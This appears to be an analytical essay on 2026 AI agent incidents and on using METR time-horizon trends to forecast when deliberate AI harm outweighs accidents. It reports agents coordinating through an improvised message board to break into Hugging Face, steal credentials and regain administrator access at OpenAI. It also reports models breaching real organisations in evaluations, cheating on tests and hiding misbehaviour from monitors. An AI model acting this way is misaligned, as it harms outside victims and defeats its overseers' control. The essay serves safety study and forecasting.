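Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, when agents were breaking further into its internal network. OpenAI connected the two cases the next day, 69 days after the first note.

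#### What harm followed

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also used an outside company's test application and a stranger's account on another service as staging points. OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. It restricted access to the research model and delayed some of its training runs. The agents gained enough access to do great damage, but no one has reported that they tried to destroy anything.

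OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" but also a rare combination of circumstances. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. In a test it devised afterward, the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in it. OpenAI also found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common over part of the research model's training, which had sometimes rewarded it. The model had therefore partly learned the behavior, which could recur elsewhere.

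METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the origins of the behavior in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it. The findings about numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than those about motive and concealment.

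#### Whether it was a rogue deployment

OpenAI had launched all these agents itself, but nobody had permitted their joint operation, and for most of its course nobody knew about it. The operation was not robust. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. The attack then faded.

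In this respect the swarm fits METR's conclusion from the spring, since it could start an operation but could not survive the loss of its members. But on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. Shutting down the original agents would not have prevented this, because it didn't depend on any of them still running.

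### Anthropic, the UK's test runs and government websites

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breaches happened in April, months before the disclosure. The news agency Anadolu reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

It is harder to say whether these breaches were deliberate. In a badly set-up hacking exercise, a model may attack a real company because it believes the company is a practice target. That would be an accident, however skillful the attack. But Anthropic judged that the model that kept calling a real setting a simulation had clear evidence that the setting was real.

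Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. METR refers to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behavior during cyber tests, a case involving 122 runs. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Such probing may do no harm, even when it is deliberate.

### Clumsy attempts came first, so far

The 2026 cases look much more like Goertzel's "sordid stumble" than Bostrom's "treacherous turn". Agents misbehaved as soon as a task gave them a reason to, wrote down what they were doing, and concealed it badly or not at all. In the Hugging Face case, they were already capable enough to succeed in plain view.

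However, these cases are weak evidence against a later treacherous turn. The agents were trying to pass a test that would end within days, so they had no reason to wait, and we can infer little from their impatience about how an agent with a lasting goal would behave. Even if a patient agent existed, we would not expect to have noticed it yet, because it would not have misbehaved so far.

Early attempts also help only if developers respond to them well. Suppose a developer catches 90% of visible cheating but only 10% of well-hidden cheating, and trains against the cases it catches until the visible cheating stops. Most of the cheating that remains will then be well hidden. The number of detected cases would fall whether the model had become more honest or just better at hiding its cheating. To tell which had happened, the developer would need an independent check, such as monitoring the model's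 reasoning without training on it.

### Has deliberate harm overtaken accidents?

If we count even trivial acts, deliberate misbehavior is probably already more common than accidents in some settings. When a model tries to cheat in 80% of its attempts at a task, accidents can hardly be more frequent. But most of this cheating happens in tests and harms nobody. Publicly reported cases of real damage include many mistaken deletions and similar errors, and nobody has shown that deliberate acts outnumber them.

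Expected harm matters most for policy, but these incidents provide the least evidence about it. The attack on Hugging Face took place without the usual safeguards and on tasks that invited cheating, so its frequency doesn't show how often attacks would happen in ordinary use. Even OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is hard to translate into a lower risk of another attack. Over 90% of the agents that were active on the board at the start of the attack soon joined in, so much depended on whether anyone created a board at all.

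If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of founding a message board that the others then join, a board is almost certain to appear. If safeguards cut each agent's chance a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, the chance that a board appears falls only about tenfold, to about 10%. With a million agents at that lower rate, a board would again be almost certain. These figures are invented, but they show that a low rate of misbehavior per agent gives less protection when agents can recruit each other.

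The strongest argument that deliberate misbehavior has already overtaken accidents rests on the worst single event. No publicly documented accident gave an AI agent nearly as much access as these agents had inside Hugging Face. They could have done far more damage than the agent at PocketOS, whose deletion affected one small company and its customers. It is less clear which victim actually lost more, because PocketOS lost data it needed, while Hugging Face mostly lost secrecy and had to repair its defenses. Settling that would require comparable estimates of their losses.

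### Why incident counts mislead

A count depends first of all on what one decides to count. Here are four ways to enter the same attack in a database:

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 |
| Hugging Face servers that ran the agents' code | 41 |
| Agents that took part | About 700 |
| Events that Hugging Face recorded | More than 17,000 |

In a list of this attack and 100 mistaken deletions, accidents could lead by 100 to 1 or deliberate acts by 7 to 1, depending on whether the attack counts as one incident or many. The UK institute's 122 runs could likewise count as one case or 122.

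Even with an agreed unit for counting incidents, we could not calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in total, which is also true of Cyera's list of accidents. If agents do ten times as much work this year as last and reported incidents triple, reported incidents per task have fallen by 70%. The recorded accidents and deliberate acts also come from different kinds of work. Many of the accidents happened to customers in everyday use, while the most serious deliberate acts happened in hacking tests, where developers had removed safeguards on purpose.

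The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. After the attack, OpenAI used improved methods to review records of millions of earlier runs and found kinds of cheating it had not noticed before. A plot of these cases by discovery date would show a surge in the summer of 2026, though much of the behavior was older. Companies also choose most of what the public hears. The Hugging Face intrusion became known partly because an outside victim announced it. A similar attack confined to a developer's own network might never have appeared on any list of incidents.

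When agents successfully hide deliberate acts, incident records undercount those acts relative to accidents. An agent that deletes a database by mistake doesn't try to hide it, and the owner soon notices. Suppose agents commit 100 harmful deliberate acts in one year and people discover half of them. The next year agents commit 200, but they hide them better and people discover only a fifth. The recorded number falls from 50 to 40 while the true number doubles. Deliberate harm could become more common than accidents while the number of recorded deliberate cases declines.

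Finally, many cases combine a human error with a deliberate act. OpenAI unintentionally gave its agents impossible tasks, connected them through a shared service with unknown flaws, and restarted the test after finding agents in control of that service. The agents then chose to attack another company, a choice those mistakes had made possible. Classifying the incident as only human error or only deliberate misbehavior would leave out part of the cause.

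Investigators can blame a company's procedures for a rise in incidents that more capable agents caused. Suppose a company makes 100 configuration errors in a year and its agents exploit 1% of them, causing one incident. The next year it improves its procedures and makes only 50 errors, but more capable agents exploit 10% of them, causing five incidents. Investigators would find a configuration error behind each incident and might reasonably blame the company's procedures, even though the company had halved its errors.

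## Whether the trend can date the crossing point

Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, so it is tempting to extend the line until it reaches the length of some harmful plan and read off a date. As a way of dating the crossing point, this depends on five premises:

1. Agents can cause a given harm once their time horizon reaches some threshold.
2. The horizon grows predictably enough for us to tell when it will reach the threshold.
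3. The other abilities the harm requires, such as stealth and judgment, arrive no later.
4. Agents will attempt the harm.
5. By then, accidents will do less damage than the deliberate attempts.

From the first three, we could work out when agents will become able to cause the harm. To date the crossing point, we also need to know how often agents will try and how much damage accidents will be doing by then.

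### METR's forecast for early 2026

METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the clearest attempt to forecast a harm from the trend in time horizons. It found that rogue replication was unlikely within six months. METR first checked that the model was on trend. The model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fell between the values predicted by seven-month and four-month doubling times, and was consistent with both.

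METR then resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a slightly different horizon for the model and a different growth rate for OpenAI's models, and METR projected that growth forward. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. It also treated the model as 60 days older, because OpenAI might have been using something equally capable internally before the release. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

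Other ways of extrapolating would give different numbers, so METR used a more cautious upper bound of 20 hours, which it considered justified after seeing confidential information from OpenAI. METR did not think an agent with a 20-hour horizon could manage rogue replication. Such an agent would fail more than half the time at projects that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would fail at more than one in five day-long tasks. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tests.

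METR could clear the model for six months by arguing that a 20-hour time horizon was too short for a model to cause the harm. Predicting when models could cause that harm would require knowing what time horizon is long enough, and METR gave no figure for that.

### What happened by spring

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours in December, well within the forecast. But in February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with the wide interval Lee noted, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring. So the best available agent had passed METR's worst case at about the date the worst case was meant for.

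The forecast covered only OpenAI's models and assumed no break in the trend, so these two Claude models, which Anthropic made, don't show that it was wrong. The numbers also aren't strictly comparable, because in January METR changed its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured, though most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Still, a forecast of when some agent could cause a harm needs to cover every developer.

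METR could also barely have checked the forecast with its tests. To see how long a horizon its tasks could measure, it imagined an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without the seven faulty tasks. METR would have found it hard to distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 50.

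METR's conclusion about harm held up better than its numerical estimate. Its Frontier Risk Report found that agents in early 2026 could start small rogue deployments but not make them robust. Either rogue replication requires a time horizon well above 16 hours, or the agents lacked something that a time horizon doesn't measure. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, after the six months had ended, and was a kind of harm METR had not tried to forecast. A single agent's time horizon would not have predicted when the attack happened, because hundreds of agents carried it out together.

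### The waiting time

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a threshold is

*wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present horizon)*

The logarithm gives the number of doublings that remain. Going from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months the wait is 7.2 months. The table starts from an illustrative 40 hours, roughly the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

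| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

With September 2026 as the starting point, these dates run from April 2027 to January 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that models would have a horizon of about six months by early 2028 if the faster pace continued. The formula gives nearly the same answer from the later starting point.

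Some errors in the data would shift the forecast dates by less than a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change the 20-month wait by at most two months. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. This would shift every date by about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47% and bring the dates forward by one to four months.

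ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that would change the doubling time itself. If METR did, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's data suggest, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

The choice between a doubling time of 3.6 months and one of 7 months matters more the further away the threshold is. It changes the forecast date by seven months if the threshold is a work-month, but by nearly 20 months if it is a work-year.

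### Nobody has measured a threshold

The work-month and the work-year are only examples. No one has shown that any particular harm corresponds to either, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. Few people have carried out anything like a self-sustaining operation against determined opponents, so METR could hardly time them, and no person has done it by working as a thousand copies, as an AI might. METR's existing tasks, which Witkin criticizes for having no opponents, are a poor substitute.

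A time horizon is also not a line between what an agent can do and what it can't. If success fell off with task length as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would already complete about 24% of work-month tasks and 4% of work-year tasks. (These figures stretch METR's curve well beyond the tasks anyone has tested.)

Whether a 4% success rate is enough depends on oversight. If overseers notice only one failure in a hundred and each attempt is independent, the retry formula gives the agent about an 80% chance of eventually succeeding. If they catch every failure, the agent may need an 80% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. For a work-month plan, that requires a 50% horizon of about 900 hours, which the trend would reach in 16 months at the faster pace or 31 months at the slower one. The plan might therefore be feasible now at a company with lax oversight, but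 not for more than a year at one that catches every failure.

### Allowing for messier work

If Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI is constant, the benchmark horizon has to be 33 times longer before agents reach the same threshold in real work. That takes five more doublings, which adds 18 months at the faster pace or 35 at the slower. Agents would then reach a work-month horizon in real work after 26 or 50 months, and a work-year horizon after 38 or 75.

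The correction no longer works if the gap is growing. The real horizon is the benchmark horizon divided by the gap, so their growth rates subtract:

*1 / real doubling time = 1 / benchmark doubling time − 1 / gap's doubling time*

If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the gap doubles every year, the real horizon doubles every 5.1 months. If the gap also doubles every 3.6 months, the real horizon doesn't grow. A forecaster therefore has to predict the gap as well as the benchmark horizon, but companies have published less than a year of data on the gap.

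If the horizons implied by OpenAI's success rates from March and October 2026 keep growing at the same pace, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks will reach a work-month in about two and a half years. The 80% horizon, which doubles about every 20 months, will take about 15 years to get there.

Neither number is a serious forecast, since each comes from two points. But both come from the same data and differ only in how reliable the agent has to be.

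### Why the trend may bend

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon, and checked how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit on those three was a pair of straight lines, with models trained to reason improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

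Small differences in the shape of the curve shift distant dates substantially. The projected 20 months to reach a work-year shrinks to 16 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and grows to 26 if each takes 10% longer.

#### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence for further acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as they had before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and that they held about 15 interviews.

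That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

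Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that outsiders can't test. thezvi notes that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress was steady except for a single jump at Mythos. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also had data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of it, a figure METR called uncertain. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them quickly and a company speeds up less than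 its individual employees do.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to tell by how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended removing much of the evidence, saying it could show competitors how to go faster. He conceded that the removal makes METR's work harder to check.

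Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. In an analysis Naam cites, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much of the gain came from AI. If AI is driving the acceleration, doubling times should keep shrinking because better models will produce still better ones sooner, but if spending is driving it, the pace will last only as long as budgets keep growing this fast.

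Higher spending and more use of AI are hard to separate, partly because using AI costs money. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. An economist could record that as higher spending, and METR could record it as more use of AI. METR's point about training compute doesn't separate the two either, since companies also spend on experiments, staff and running agents.

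A forecaster also has to avoid counting the acceleration twice. The 3.6-month doubling time covers most of 2026, so it may already reflect some of the speedup that METR found. Halving it to 1.8 months because progress has "doubled" would be a mistake unless the speedup is still to come.

#### Reasons for a slowdown

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that horizons had grown quickly because developers were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budgets, developers can't increase it tenfold without increasing the whole budget, so progress should slow. Total spending on chips also can't keep multiplying much past 2030, when the next steps would cost trillions of dollars.

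The 50% horizon showed little sign of this slowdown by autumn 2026. A commenter on the post had argued that the 80% horizon returned to its older, slower growth after OpenAI's o3. That would fit the slow growth of the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks.

Developers or governments could also slow progress on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026.

Experts have not been good at predicting these changes in the trend. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

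### From ability to the crossing point

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would predict when a harm becomes possible only if the horizon were the last necessary ability to arrive. Agents' judgment and stealth have lagged behind their ability to carry out long tasks. Under strong oversight, the horizon will therefore probably reach any given threshold before agents can use that ability against people who are watching them, which would make the formula's date too early. Under weak oversight, or where many copies can share the work, the harm may come before the horizon reaches the threshold, which would make the date too late.

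How often agents will attempt a harm doesn't follow any known trend. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 10 times on each of three scenarios that tempt an agent into blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, though it did not assess the model's alignment. The model never took the harmful action, but with only 30 runs, the true rate could still be almost 10%. When METR checked 385 runs on its ordinary tasks, it confirmed 14 cases of cheating, or about 4%. An agent's attempt rate can therefore be low for one kind of misbehavior and substantial for another. Eight months later, agents from the same company attacked Hugging Face to pass a test.

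We can use the invented company to see how much the attempt rate matters. Its agents cause $1 of accidental harm per task and attempt deliberate harm on 1 task in 100,000, and each successful attempt costs $10 million. Deliberate harm therefore exceeds accidental harm once more than 1% of attempts succeed. If agents make fewer attempts, a larger share must succeed to reach the crossing point, so it comes later. The table assumes that the success rate rises with the horizon as steeply as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

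| Attempt rate | Success rate at the crossing point | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | None | None |
| 1 in 500,000 | 5% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 in 2 million | 20% | 20 months | 39 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | Never crosses | Never crosses |

A twentyfold error in the attempt rate therefore shifts the crossing point by as much as the entire wait for a work-year. Nobody knows real attempt rates anywhere near that precisely. OpenAI's preliminary estimate is that its product safeguards cut hacking attempts more than a hundredfold, which would be enough to prevent the crossing in this example. But the example assumes that agents act separately, whereas the ones that attacked Hugging Face acted together.

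Accidental harm affects the date less, as long as it changes slowly. If it halved to 50 cents a task, deliberate harm would overtake it at a success rate of 0.5%, about four months earlier at the faster pace or nine months earlier at the slower one. If wider permissions doubled accidental harm, the crossing point would come later by about the same amount, unless those permissions also made deliberate acts more harmful.

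### What current forecasts date

The METR report on Anthropic led many forecasters to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, is among those expecting the fastest progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He means a period in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly, not a harmful act by agents.

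thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with AI Futures but not by much. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. *METR Time Horizons* was somewhat slower. Writing before the latest acceleration, its author gave a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, or roughly early 2029.

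These dates are for research automation or general AI. Either could make deliberate harm more likely by producing far more capable agents, but deliberate harm requires neither, since agents attacked Hugging Face without having automated AI research. An AI system that had automated research might also do no deliberate harm if its goals were good or its developers kept it under control.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself, comes closest to forecasting directly when harm will occur. Mother Jones quotes him as saying there is "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. According to the magazine, most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are a few years away. His forecast also concerns only the worst single event. Such an event could happen while accidents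 still caused more incidents, and smaller deliberate acts could overtake accidents in expected harm without it.

The older *AI 2027* forecast shows how relying on horizons can mislead a forecaster. Naam says that in its fast scenario, agents could by late 2026 do coding tasks that take people months, and calculates that this is more than a hundred times the length of the tasks agents can do in real research. *AI 2027* had warned that benchmarks and real work might differ considerably. On the benchmark itself, a horizon of a working week is still well short of several months, but at the current pace it would reach that length within about a year.

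### Setting the next test date

The trend is more useful for deciding when a safety assessment expires than for dating the crossing point. This requires only a horizon up to which the assessment is valid and a cautious estimate of how soon agents could exceed it. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used this approach, and its weakness was the narrow choice of developer.

Suppose evaluators have good evidence that agents with horizons below 160 hours can't sustain a rogue deployment at a particular company. If the estimated horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach the limit in about seven months. But the true horizon could be 2.3 times the estimate, or 92 hours, and the doubling time could be three months, in which case agents would reach the limit in 2.4 months. If the developer also has unreleased models that are 60 days ahead, those models would reach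 it in less than two weeks, so the next test is due before then.

Evaluators can reasonably use the fast end of every range when they schedule the next assessment. If they schedule it too early, they run an extra round of tests, but if they schedule it too late, the company relies on an assessment that no longer applies. Someone forecasting the crossing point who also used the fast end of every range would usually predict the harm too soon.

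They also have to define the period in advance. METR's assessment of GPT-5 covered further development up to an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later judged this circular, because nobody can tell whether the assessment covers a new model without first measuring how much better it is. It planned to define the period in future assessments by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power.

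A re-test date is useful only if the company has committed to act when a test shows that agents have passed a limit. Anthropic has made one such commitment. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. In October, METR's central estimate put Anthropic almost exactly there, but the range was too wide to settle the question. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, thought Anthropic had already passed it. If Anthropic had waited the usual six months for the next assessment, the result would have come in February.
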